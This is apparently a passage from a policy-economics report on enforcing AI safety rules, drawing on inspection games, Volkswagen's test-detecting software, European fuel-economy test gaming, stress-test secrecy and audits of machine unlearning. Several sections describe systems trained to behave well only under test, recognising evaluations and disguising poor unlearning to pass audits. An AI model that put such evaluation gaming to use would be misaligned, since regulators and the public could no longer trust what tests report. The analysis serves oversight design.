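Innes's result relies on there being violators who would not be deterred anyway, so it doesn't help a regulator facing a single developer with c = 20. The charge for self-reporting would have to be at least 20, or the developer would pay it instead of doing the safety work. Even then, the developer would prefer to evade whenever evasion cost less than 20, so the regulator would need the same 4.58. Letting developers pay to skip safety work is also hard to defend when the harm could be very large or the regulator isn't sure how large it is. It is acceptable in the example only because the work costs 60 and prevents 50 of harm.

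Reducing penalties for firms that report wrongdoing can also backfire. *Crime and punishment: When tougher antitrust enforcement leads to higher overcharge* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) models a cartel, a group of firms that illegally agree on prices. The firms choose how far to raise the price and how much to spend on hiding the agreement. Under a leniency programme, a firm that informs on the others pays a smaller fine.

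In this model, the cartel survives only if each member expects to gain more by staying silent than by informing. A higher fine makes silence less attractive, so the members spend more on hiding the cartel to lower the risk of detection. The lower risk makes a bigger price increase profitable, so the higher fine leads to a more serious offence.

According to Jensen and colleagues, this happens only when the fine increases equally for large and small offences. If the fine instead rises more steeply with the seriousness of the offence, the cartel raises prices by less. The effect is also weaker if the firms can keep their illegal profits after getting caught, because a larger profit then makes informing more tempting. Without a leniency programme, a higher fine always reduces the overcharge.

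The cartel model depends on partners who might betray each other. A developer that evades on its own has no partners, so Innes's argument is probably the better guide to its behaviour. The cartel model would matter if evasion required cooperation, for instance from a testing contractor that agreed to overlook something.

### How much evidence should fail a system

A regulator can also respond to evasion by changing its standard of proof, the amount of evidence it needs before it penalises a developer. The usual standard in civil cases, preponderance of the evidence, is met when a violation is more likely than not.

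Much of the earlier literature favoured a standard of proof stronger than preponderance. Mungan and Samuel (2019), in *Mimicking, errors, and the optimal standard of proof*, find that the best standard is weaker than preponderance when guilty defendants spend money to look innocent, so the state should punish on less evidence. Mungan (2020) gets the opposite result when people spend money to avoid an audit. A stronger standard makes people less likely to lose if audited, so avoiding an audit is worth less to them and they spend less on it.

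Which of the two results applies depends on the kind of evasion the developer spends money on. Training a system to behave well under test mimics a safe system, which favours failing systems on weaker evidence. Keeping a system just below the size at which testing is required avoids the audit, which favours requiring stronger evidence to fail a system. Mungan's 2020 model also allows innocent people to pay to avoid an audit, as a careful developer might if it feared that its safe system would fail.

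### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Car emissions testing is one of the few areas in which researchers have been able to measure evasion, because they can drive the same car in the laboratory and on the road. Both regulators and carmakers had decades of experience with it. According to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since the 1970s repeatedly found manufacturers using "defeat devices", parts or software that disable a car's emission controls.

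EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016, had Volkswagen's test-detecting software. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful air pollutants.

Engineers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem with a small study (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They put portable equipment in three diesel cars to measure emissions and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They drove one of the cars almost 4,000 km more, between California and Washington State, and put two of the cars through the standard laboratory test.

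Two of the three cars were below the nitrogen oxide standard in the laboratory but not on the road, where one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the other 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The third car met the standard except on the hilly route. Yacobucci identifies it as a BMW and takes its results as a sign that Volkswagen could have met the standard with existing technology.

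Some gap between the laboratory and the road is normal. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), the engineer Dan Carder said that a three- to fourfold difference over a whole trip would not have surprised the team. The Volkswagens' results were mostly well above that. Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars, so they warned against drawing conclusions about diesels in general.

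The study was cheap. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) gives the award as about $69,387. Both official testing programmes had missed the software for years. Yacobucci reports that the EPA tested only a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory and relied on manufacturers for other checks.

In the model's terms, φ was close to zero for the standard test. The EPA could have tested thousands more cars the same way and learned little, because the software would have recognised each test. The road test raised φ because it was a different kind of test. The Volkswagen case therefore supports spending some of the evaluation budget on tests that look like ordinary use, rather than simply spending more.

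The team measured the cars on the road in spring 2013, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to the test-detecting software until September 2015. In the meantime, the company blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall. An AI developer could similarly explain a suspicious result as a bug, so the regulator would need money to investigate the explanation as well as to run the test.

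A developer is deterred by the penalty it expects when it decides whether to evade. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims, on top of earlier settlements. The company may not have expected a penalty that large, so its case doesn't show that a large F fails to deter. Carder and colleagues note that Volkswagen settled a US case over defeat devices in 1974 for $120,000.

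### Fuel-economy tests across Europe

The Volkswagen case involved one firm breaking the law, but Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found more widespread gaming of Europe's fuel-economy ratings, much of it not clearly illegal. The EU announced carbon-emission standards for cars in 2007 and enforced them from 2012. Compliance depended on a laboratory test that had been in use for about a decade and measured fuel consumption on a kind of treadmill.

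Carmakers could manipulate the test because they paid the facilities that ran it and the rules did not expressly forbid modifying the cars submitted. They removed optional equipment to make the cars lighter, taped over the seams and over-inflated the tyres.

Reynaert and Sallee measured the effect using records from a Dutch company that issues cards for buying fuel. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers. Each record gave the litres bought and the odometer reading, so they could calculate real fuel consumption and compare it with the official rating.

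Real fuel consumption was about 12% above the rating for cars released around 1998 and almost 55% above it for cars released in 2014. The gap grew sharply after the standards arrived, for every large carmaker in the data. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that around 65% of the improvement in the ratings since the policy began was false.

The data cover mostly company cars, whose drivers may not be typical, but that would explain the existence of a gap better than its growth. After Reynaert and Sallee controlled for season, car model, distance driven and, in some versions, the car's age, the increase was still between 34 and 46 percentage points. They call the evidence suggestive because they had no comparison group of carmakers unaffected by the standards, but they could not think of a plausible alternative explanation.

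The test procedure stayed the same while the stakes rose, with carmakers facing an average fine of €1,250 per car if they left their fleets unchanged. The growth in the gap during this period suggests that evasion responds strongly to the size of the penalty. When it does, the highest fine may not be best. The study can't show whether evasion would have responded even more strongly to frequent testing.

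Reynaert and Sallee then used a model of the car market to estimate who gained from gaming. They simulated a rule requiring each firm to cut its average rating by 5%, and compared honest compliance with gaming that met the whole target on paper. If carmakers would otherwise have complied by selling more of their efficient models, gaming left buyers about €215 per household better off, even when it completely fooled them. Buyers lost about €17 from choosing the wrong car, but gained €232 because carmakers didn't have to raise prices to shift sales.

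Gaming left buyers worse off in some versions. Without any regulation, it cost them €24 per household, because carmakers charged more for cars that only seemed efficient. When Reynaert and Sallee assumed that fuel-saving technology was cheap and worth more to buyers than it cost, gaming cost buyers €375, because they missed out on better cars.

Compared with honest compliance, gaming raised average emissions per car by about 6%, and it raised sales by 4.6% because cars seemed cheaper to run. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that the missing emission cuts had a climate cost of $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming $40 of damage per ton of carbon.

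The same could happen with an AI system. In the example, an evading developer spends 5 instead of 20 and might pass part of the saving on to its customers. Those customers would have little reason to complain about a weak test if the harm fell on other people.

In the simulation, competition made gaming more attractive. A firm that gamed alone under the regulation increased its profits by 38%, and a firm that stayed honest while all the others gamed lost 16%. The single-developer example leaves out competition. If rivals evade, an honest developer loses sales as well as paying for safety work, which has the same effect as a higher c. Raising c from 20 to 25 raises the deterrence threshold from 4.58 to 8.05, and if c reaches 30, no budget deters the developer. If a regulator lets evasion become common, the budget that would once have prevented it may therefore no longer be enough.

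## Repeated enforcement, redesigned violations and limited reviewers

The budgets calculated so far are based on a regulator that announces a level of testing, keeps to it, and deals with each developer once. Real regulators reset their priorities every year and deal with the same few developers many times, and both facts change how much a budget can achieve.

### A regulator that cannot commit

The standard model of a regulator without commitment is the inspection game, in which the developer and the regulator choose at the same time. Suppose again that skipping the safety work saves the developer €20 million and that getting caught costs it €100 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that an inspection costs €2 million and always finds a violation, instead of using the detection curve. Catching a violation is worth €40 million to the regulator because it prevents that much of the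 €50 million in harm.

In equilibrium, each side acts at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. The developer is indifferent when 100 times the chance of an inspection equals the 20 it would save by violating, so the regulator inspects 20% of the time. The regulator is indifferent when 40 times the chance of a violation equals the 2 it spends on an inspection, so the developer violates 5% of the time.

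| Change to the example | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| Penalty doubles to 200 | 10% | 5% |
| Saving from skipping the work rises to 30 | 30% | 5% |
| Inspection cost halves to 1 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Value of a catch doubles to 80 | 20% | 2.5% |

Doubling the penalty does not change the violation rate. If the regulator kept inspecting 20% of the time, every developer would comply. Inspections would then find nothing, so the regulator would cut them until violating was worthwhile again. Halving the cost of an inspection does halve the violation rate, because the regulator is then willing to inspect when violations are rarer.

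Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, showed that under many conditions a heavier penalty leaves crime unchanged at equilibrium and reduces law enforcement, a result called the penalty paradox. He concluded that a government that wants less crime has to change the police's payoffs. For AI, the corresponding advice would be to make evaluations cheaper to run, or to reward evaluators for what they find.

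A regulator that could commit to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time would get full compliance, at a total cost to society of about 20.4 per developer, including 0.4 for inspections. Without commitment, the regulator spends the same amount on inspections, but the total is 21.5 because one developer in twenty violates. Doubling the penalty halves inspection spending to 0.2 but doesn't lower the total, because inspections then prevent only half as much harm.

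Commitment also helps a regulator that has a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that if the inspector can commit to its equilibrium strategy, the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections remain. An agency with a yearly allotment could therefore lose this deterrent once the allotment is gone, since a developer that knows this faces no inspection until the next year.

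### Evidence on the penalty paradox

Some field evidence fits the paradox. Rauhut (2009) notes in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that many field studies could not confirm that higher punishment reduces crime, and that the inspection game can explain this because it treats the enforcers as rational too.

Laboratory evidence points against the paradox. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested it and reached the conclusion in its title. The paradox requires each side to predict the other's response and adjust fully, and people don't reason that far. AI developers and regulators have more time and better advice than participants in an experiment, so they may come closer to the theory. However, a regulator whose legislature fixes its budget for several years can't cut inspections quickly, which would also preserve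 some of the effect of a heavier penalty.

The result also depends on the payoffs assigned to the two sides. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt Tsebelis's game with payoffs drawn from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. The advice about rewarding enforcers is also disputed. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, uses the same game to derive that rewarding them increases crime.

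In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), citizens and inspectors copy peers who did better in the last encounter instead of calculating an equilibrium. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium rates. In smaller ones, chance eventually leads everyone within each population to do the same thing. Crime is more likely to die out when the penalty is either high or barely above the gain from crime, and most likely to take over at penalties in between.

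When inspectors are very few compared with citizens, the penalty stops mattering in the model and the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime begins below the rate at which inspecting is worthwhile (5% in the example), all the inspectors stop. No inspectors are then left for others to copy, and everyone becomes a criminal. An AI regulator doesn't work by imitation, but something similar could happen if it disbanded its testing team after a few years of finding little and could not easily rebuild it.

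*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to training AI models. One model answers a question, another decides whether to flag the answer for checking, and training rewards replace fines and salaries. The equilibrium shows the same paradox, in which a larger penalty for a bad answer lowers the rate of auditing. The paper also includes the cost of false alarms. If every inspection of a compliant developer cost the regulator another 5, say in complaints and legal challenges, the violation rate in the example would rise from 5% to 7/45, or about 16%.

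Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards continually as the two models adapt. On programming tasks with a small language model, this reduced confident wrong answers by up to 52% compared with their best alternative. A regulator can't rewrite its penalties every week, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a government would fare.

### When inspectors are already working at full capacity

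The paradox also assumes that the regulator could inspect more developers. Suppose it has staff to inspect only 15% of them. Violating then costs a developer 15 on average and saves it 20, so every developer violates. Each inspection costs 2 and is sure to catch a violation, which is worth 40 to the regulator, so it inspects as many developers as it can. But it can't reach the 20% needed to change anyone's behaviour.

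The total cost to society is then 44.3 per developer, compared with 21.5 if the regulator has the capacity to inspect 20% of the time. The missing capacity would cost only 0.1 per developer. A heavier penalty would also solve the problem, since a penalty of 200 reduces the required inspection rate to 10%. Raising the penalty therefore has a large effect on violations when capacity is short and, in theory, none when capacity is ample.

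*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) calls this situation a capacity trap. The inspector makes its greatest effort, the firm violates anyway, and the chance of an audit stays below the level that would deter the firm. That level depends on how reliable audits are. If an inspection in the example caught only half of violations, the regulator would have to inspect 40% of the time, and developers would violate 10% of the time instead of 5%. An agency in the trap may have a full schedule and catch many violations, so a review of its staff's effort would not reveal the problem.

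### Testing in order to learn

A regulator without commitment may also keep testing to gain information. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models a regulator that doesn't know whether the current risk is high or low. The risk changes over time without anyone observing it, as when a new software vulnerability starts to circulate and later disappears. Opportunities to offend arise only while the risk is high, so the regulator learns that it is high by catching an offender, which it can do only while monitoring.

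Che and colleagues compare three ways to decide how much to monitor. The first ignores violations caught in the past. The second uses them to estimate the current risk, but monitors only when the immediate benefit covers the cost. The third, which performs best, also counts the value of what the regulator will learn. In the long run, the second does no better than the first, because the regulator stops monitoring wherever things seem safe and then doesn't notice when they become dangerous.

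The value of learning from inspections can partly replace a commitment to inspect. In the example, the violation rate is the inspection cost divided by the value of a catch. If each inspection also taught the regulator something worth 1, its net cost would fall from 2 to 1, and violations would fall from 5% to 2.5%. Developers would violate less because they would know the regulator was going to inspect anyway in order to learn. This is an argument for giving the enforcement agency a research mission, or at least for not separating enforcement and research entirely.

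The benefit disappears if offenders can see the same data as the regulator. Che and colleagues find that all three policies then lead to exactly the same losses. They also assume a large population of potential offenders, each too small to consider how its own behaviour affects the regulator's future monitoring. That suits a bank watching millions of accounts better than a regulator watching a few AI companies, whose every release shapes what the regulator looks for next. (Testing to learn what kind of developer the regulator is dealing with is a separate problem, to do with the precision of tests.)

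### Violations that come back in a new form

In the models so far, catching a violation ends it. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies a firm that can respond to a penalty by redesigning the violation, at some cost, so that the regulator has to detect it again. An AI developer that fails an evaluation might similarly retrain its model to fix the reported failures but leave the underlying weakness in place.

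In Jin and colleagues' model, the regulator commits in advance to a detection technology but can penalise the firm only up to a limit. They find three possible equilibria: the firm complies fully, it causes harm until the regulator recognises the violation and then stops, or it keeps returning with a redesigned violation.

A made-up example shows how these outcomes arise. Suppose a violation saves the developer 2 a month and does 5 of harm a month. Each time the regulator detects a violation, the developer pays a penalty of 10 and can then spend 6 on a redesign to start again. If the monthly chance of detection is q, a violation lasts 1/q months on average and saves the developer 2/q. The first violation is profitable if 2/q is more than 10, and each later one is profitable if 2/q is more than 16. The developer complies if q is above 20%, violates once if q is between 12.5% and 20%, and keeps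 redesigning if q is below 12.5%.

| Monthly chance of detection | What the developer does | Cases in ten years | Harm in ten years (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | redesigns every time | 6 | 600 |
| 10% | redesigns every time | 12 | 600 |
| 15% | stops when first caught | 1 | about 33 |
| 25% | complies | 0 | 0 |

Going from 5% to 10% doubles the regulator's caseload but leaves the harm unchanged. Over the ten years, the regulator would win all twelve of its cases and collect 120 in fines, but the developer would still have a net gain. Jin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about monitoring with AI tools, which can end persistent redesign only if investment in it passes a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring may add to the workload without reducing the total harm, an effect they call congestion.

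Jin and colleagues find that if the firm can also use AI to make redesign cheaper, the regulator needs a higher chance of detection to stop persistent redesign. In the example, cutting the cost of a redesign from 6 to 2 raises this threshold from 12.5% to 16.7%. A regulator still at 15% would go from facing one case and 33 of harm to facing 18 cases and 600 of harm. The threshold for a single act of evasion also rises when evasion becomes cheaper.

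A larger penalty for repeat offences would help in the example. If the penalty doubled to 20 after the developer was first caught, redesign would be worthwhile for the developer only when q was below 7.7%. But the regulator would have to show that the new violation is a version of the old one, which the developer would dispute. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article with a similar argument, separates detection from recognition and treats enforcement as dependent on how quickly an agency learns new patterns of conduct. It concludes that agencies should become better at adapting, and that frustration with case-by-case enforcement doesn't automatically justify setting broad rules in advance.

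### More alarms than reviewers

Jin and colleagues find that when automated monitoring flags violations for human review and there are too few reviewers, the accuracy of the AI triage, especially its false-alarm rate, matters as much as how intensively the regulator monitors.

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 reports a month about AI systems, 20 of which describe real violations. Its software flags 90% of the real violations and 10% of the harmless reports, which makes 18 + 98 = 116 flags. If the staff can review only 58, and can't tell in advance which are real, they confirm 9 violations on average. Software that flagged every real violation would raise this only to about 10, because the staff could still review only 58 flags. If the software still flagged 90% of real violations but only 4% of harmless reports, there would be about 57 flags, so the staff could review them all and would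 confirm 18 violations.

Hiring more reviewers would work just as well, so the choice depends on which is cheaper. Either way, a regulator that spends its whole budget on finding suspicious behaviour and none on checking it will waste much of the money. The EU's AI Office, with just over 40 people in its safety unit, could quickly run short of reviewers if its contractors' tests produced many doubtful results.

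### Firms that learn where the line is

Developers can also adapt without getting caught by learning exactly where the legal limit lies and staying next to it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates this for machine-readable rules, which firms can test their conduct against. The simulation's parameters are not estimated from any industry.

Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. The firms choose among seven strategies, which range from doing more than the rule requires to testing its boundary, using loopholes and openly violating it. Most of the cheaper strategies do more harm. The firms learn by trial and error which strategies are profitable and copy successful competitors. There were 30 runs for each type of regulation, and the results are averages over the last 30% of each run.

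| Type of regulation | Average consumer harm |
|---|---|
| Vague rule, never updated | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable rule, never updated | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable rule, updated when harm or crowding at the limit rises | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable rule, run by a regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.183 |
| Anti-gaming design | 0.177 |

The harm scores have no natural unit, but in the simulation a fully careful firm scores 0.03 and an open violator 0.265. Making the rule machine-readable raised harm, because firms could more easily find profitable positions near the limit. Updating the rule reduced harm by only about 4%, and firms mostly moved to the new limit.

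The anti-gaming design has the same expected number of audits as a regulator without it. It randomly varies which firms get the most attention and adds an outcome guardrail, a review triggered by signs of actual harm even if the firm complies with the rule. These signs are noisy, and some arrive late. The design lowered harm by about 12% compared with the machine-readable rule that was never updated. That only brought harm back to roughly the level under the vague rule, so the reason to prefer the design over the vague rule is the other advantages of a clear rule, such as fewer honest mistakes.

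In a separate set of 12 runs, He tested raising audit capacity alone. Increasing the audit probability from 12% to 16% gave a harm score of 0.196, while the anti-gaming design scored 0.177 with audits still at 12%. Removing the guardrail from the design raised harm to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179, so almost all of the improvement came from the guardrail's outcome checks.

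The comparison makes the guardrail look slightly better than it is. The regulator's intervention rate rose from 4.1% under the never-updated rule to 9.8% under the anti-gaming design, and the fixed audit budget doesn't cover the cost of the extra interventions. The guardrail also works only if harm is visible. An AI regulator could probably see a rise in fraud complaints about a chatbot, but it could not wait for visible harm from a system that helps people make biological weapons. For risks of that kind, it has to rely on testing before release.

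### Auditing whether a model has forgotten

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of auditing to AI developers' duty under data-protection laws in the EU and China, which give people the right to have their personal data deleted. Deleting a record from a database doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing that influence without retraining the model from scratch. It usually makes the model somewhat worse, so developers have a reason to do it badly.

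The developer in the model chooses how thoroughly to unlearn data, measured by a number ε that is smaller when unlearning is more thorough. Very roughly, ε limits how far the probability of any result can differ between the AI model after unlearning and one that never saw the data. With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.1, and with ε = 2, by a factor of at most about 7.4. The AI model's loss in performance is proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of the training data that users want removed.

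The auditor can't see ε. It runs a number of statistical tests, and if the developer fails any of them, the auditor imposes a fine and orders the developer to do the unlearning properly. Running more tests costs more but catches poor unlearning more often.

Lin and colleagues find that it can be best for the auditor to run fewer tests as deletion requests increase. If the share of data to remove doubles, the developer has to let ε rise fourfold to keep its performance loss the same, so it has a strong reason to unlearn less thoroughly. Poorer unlearning is easier to detect, so fewer tests are enough. They point out that audits in China have recently declined while deletion requests have grown. This is consistent with their result, but a shrinking regulatory budget could also explain the decline in audits.

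This depends on the developer having no way to disguise poor unlearning. The developer chooses only ε, and a larger ε always makes it easier to catch. That would no longer hold if the developer could recognise the auditor's tests and pass them despite poor unlearning. A regulator that had cut its testing would then miss more violations when there were more requests to ignore.

Lin and colleagues also compare audits in which the auditor keeps its inspection intensity undisclosed, so both sides choose at the same time as in the inspection game, with audits in which it discloses the intensity first and the developer responds. Keeping the intensity undisclosed gives the auditor an informational advantage, but they prove that disclosure is more cost-effective because it commits the auditor. In experiments with real data, disclosed auditing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the developer's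 by up to 75% compared with an existing benchmark method. Both figures are best cases, and the first may be so large only because the benchmark payoff was close to zero. These results apply to disclosing how much the auditor will inspect, not to publishing the tests themselves.

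## Secret, random and published tests

A regulator can announce how much testing it will do and still keep the questions secret. Secret questions make evasion harder, which raises φ (the remaining detection share) in the model. In the running example, raising φ from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the required budget from €4.58 million to €1.78 million, so secrecy that achieves this is worth up to €2.80 million per developer.

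φ can be read as the share of questions that developers haven't seen, if every question contributes equally to detection and evasion defeats all the public questions and none of the private ones. Raising φ from 0.25 to 0.5 then means replacing a quarter of the test with private questions. Replacing another quarter, which raises φ to 0.75, saves only another 0.67. Going beyond 0.75 saves nothing more, because by then evasion is no longer worthwhile.

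The first private questions help the most. If the whole test is public and φ is 0, no budget deters the developer, and society bears 50 of harm. If a quarter of the questions are private, the regulator can deter the developer by spending 4.58, and the total cost to society falls to 24.6. So a regulator that can't afford a fully secret test still gains a lot from a partly secret one.

The regulator can also use the same private questions on several developers. Suppose the questions cost €9.08 million, the reported price of the EU's tender for technical assistance, and save €2.80 million per developer, a figure invented for illustration. They would pay for themselves once the regulator had evaluated four developers. But developers learn something each time the regulator uses a question. Firms that can't predict a test may also give up things that would have passed, a loss that doesn't appear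 in the regulator's budget.

### Why a secret test makes banks too cautious

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, runs an annual stress test that uses models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. Banks have complained for years that these models are secret. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) examines whether the regulator should show banks its models before the test.

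In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate from its own model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but investing in it is good for society only if the asset would hold up well enough. A bank that picks the risky asset passes the test if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

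A made-up example shows what goes wrong under each policy. A bank has found a loan portfolio that is equally likely to be bad, fair or good, and only the bank knows which. To society, a bad portfolio is worth −30, a fair one 10 and a good one 30. The bank gains 4 from any portfolio that passes and loses 6 from any that fails, so it invests only when the chance of passing is at least 60%. Bad, fair and good portfolios pass a hard test 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, and an easier test 30%, 70% and 95% of the time.

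If the regulator publishes its model, the bank can check in advance which portfolios will pass and buy any of them, including bad ones that the model overrates. If the regulator keeps the model secret and the test is hard, the bank avoids bad portfolios but also fair ones, because a 50% chance of passing isn't enough. If the test is secret and easier, the bank buys fair and good portfolios and still avoids bad ones.

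| Policy | Average value to society if failing costs the bank 6 | Average value if failing costs it 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published, hard test | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Secret, hard test | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| Published, easier test | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Secret, easier test | 11.8 | 8.8 |
| Partly disclosed, easier test | 9.7 | 10.8 |

In the middle column, publishing the test is better than keeping it secret if the regulator must use the hard test, but the secret, easier test is better than either. Leitner and Williams prove more generally that a regulator that can set the pass mark freely always does better by hiding its model than by revealing it. Secrecy prevents gaming, and an easier test prevents the excessive caution that secrecy would otherwise cause.

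Partial disclosure can do better still when banks lose little by failing. In the right-hand column, a bank loses only 1.5 if it fails, so it invests whenever its chance of passing is above about 27%. Bad portfolios pass the secret, easier test 30% of the time, so the bank invests in those too. The regulator could make the test harder, but it would then reject many fair portfolios.

Instead, the regulator can tell the bank whether its estimate is high enough to pass even the hard test. If it is, the bank is sure to pass and invests in any portfolio. If it isn't, the bank learns that its chances are worse than it thought. A bad portfolio now has only a 22% chance of passing, so the bank avoids it, but fair and good ones are still worth the risk. The gain over the secret, hard test is small here (10.8 against 10.7), and it depends on the regulator sticking to its rule for choosing the message.

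Leitner and Williams also find cases in which publishing the test works better than keeping it secret. This can happen when the regulator can't adjust the pass mark, as with the hard test in the middle column, or when it has to apply the same mark to very different banks. In the extreme case, half the banks don't care about failing and the other half can't bear any risk of it. A secret test then leaves the first half as reckless as before and stops the second half from investing at all, and no single pass mark solves both problems. AI developers differ in a similar way, since a large company can survive a failed evaluation but a start-up with only one product may not. A secret test might therefore drive small, careful developers out of the market without much affecting large ones.

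If there were no limit on the penalty for failure, the regulator could get very close to the best possible outcome by keeping its model secret, passing almost everyone and heavily penalizing the few that fail. This is Becker's argument for heavy, rare penalties again, and the same caps on fines limit it.

The case for an easier test is weaker when the worst outcome is a catastrophe, because an easier test relies on the firm's fear of failing. Suppose a bad portfolio is worth −3,000 instead of −30, a bank loses 6 if it fails, and one bank in fifty ignores the risk and invests in anything. The secret, easier test is then worth 5.8 on average, and the secret, hard test is worth 7.0. For AI systems that might help someone build a biological weapon, a regulator would probably have to accept that a hard, secret test will keep some safe systems off the market.

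### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The Federal Reserve used to keep most details of its models secret. Leitner and Williams quote Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, warning in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks "game the system" by taking risks in areas the test captured poorly. In 2019, the Federal Reserve released more about its models but withheld the full details, explaining that banks could use them to change their results without changing their risks. It also worried that banks would copy its models instead of building their own, creating a "model monoculture" in which they all missed the same dangers.

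In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of each stress-test model, along with the reasons for its modelling choices. Each year, it would also ask for public comments on the recession scenarios and on any material change to the models. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a staff memo to the board, sets out the plan.

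The staff expected disclosure to bring more public accountability, useful criticism from academics and analysts, and fewer surprises for banks. They also listed two costs. Disclosure could contribute to a model monoculture, and the comment process could delay changes to the models while risks built up in areas that the test treated mildly.

Since 2020, the results have helped determine each bank's stress capital buffer, which is shareholders' money required on top of the basic minimum. A bank that looks safer in the test needs a smaller buffer. According to the Federal Reserve's formal proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), banks that understood their capital requirements better could plan better and might lend more.

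Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the proposal in a comment letter. It argued that banks were already gaming the test with the information they had, and that publishing the full details would let them game it perfectly. The Federal Reserve had said that disclosure would help firms assess how changes in their business would affect their results, which Better Markets called the definition of gaming. It predicted that the buffers of most tested banks would settle at the 2.5% minimum, and that banks would use the comment process to object to any scenario or model that increased their own losses.

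The sentence Better Markets objected to covers both gaming the test and responding as the regulator intends. A bank that learns the test penalises risky property loans might make fewer of them, or it might switch to loans that are just as risky but that the model rates as safe. Publishing the model makes both responses easier, and which one banks choose depends on how well the model measures risk. When a developer trains an AI model to refuse more requests, regulators likewise have to ask whether the model is safer or only scores better on the test.

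Better Markets also complained of delay, and it had some evidence for this. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first correct its models in response to comments. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, described the wait as a chance to fix deficiencies. The final scenarios for 2026 were substantially similar to those the Federal Reserve had proposed in October, so the first round of comments doesn't seem to have weakened them much.

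On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to adopt the stress test reforms (Campbell (2026), *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve will ask for comments on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. According to its announcement (Federal Reserve (2026)), the aims are more transparency and accountability and less volatile capital requirements.

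Leitner and Williams's model doesn't settle whether this was a mistake. It supports secrecy if the regulator can adjust the difficulty of the test, but the Federal Reserve tests 32 banks, from credit-card companies to investment banks, with one set of models, which is close to the case where openness can be better. Evidence will take time because new buffers aren't due until 2027. A fall in banks' estimated losses wouldn't prove gaming, since banks might have become safer. To tell the difference, someone would have to compare the estimates with a measure that banks can't optimise for, as researchers did when they compared official fuel-economy ratings with fuel-card records.

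An AI regulator may not be able to keep its tests secret. A developer that loses access to a market because of a secret test has reason to ask a court to make the regulator disclose it. If the court agreed, the regulator would lose the benefit of secrecy after it had paid for the private questions.

### When to announce what will be tested

A regulator that can test only a little can do better by announcing the content of a test than by hiding it. According to Leitner and Williams, the economist Edward Lazear showed in 2006 that if people don't respond much to penalties, an overseer who can monitor only a few of their activities may gain by announcing which ones.

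Suppose AI safety work covers ten risk areas and costs €2 million in each. The regulator can test only some of the areas, but a test always finds missing work, and the penalty is €5 million for each area that fails. If the regulator announces which areas it will test, the developer does the work only in those. If it picks areas at random and keeps them secret, the developer does the work everywhere or nowhere, depending on whether the expected penalty in each area reaches €2 million.

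With three tests, each area has a 30% chance of selection. The expected penalty is €1.5 million per area, which is too low for the developer to do any safety work if the selection is secret. If the regulator announces the three areas, the developer makes those three safe. With four tests, the expected penalty reaches €2 million, and the developer makes all ten areas safe if the selection is secret but only four if it is announced. A heavier penalty reduces the number of secret tests needed. At €10 million per area, two secret tests would be enough to make all ten areas safe.

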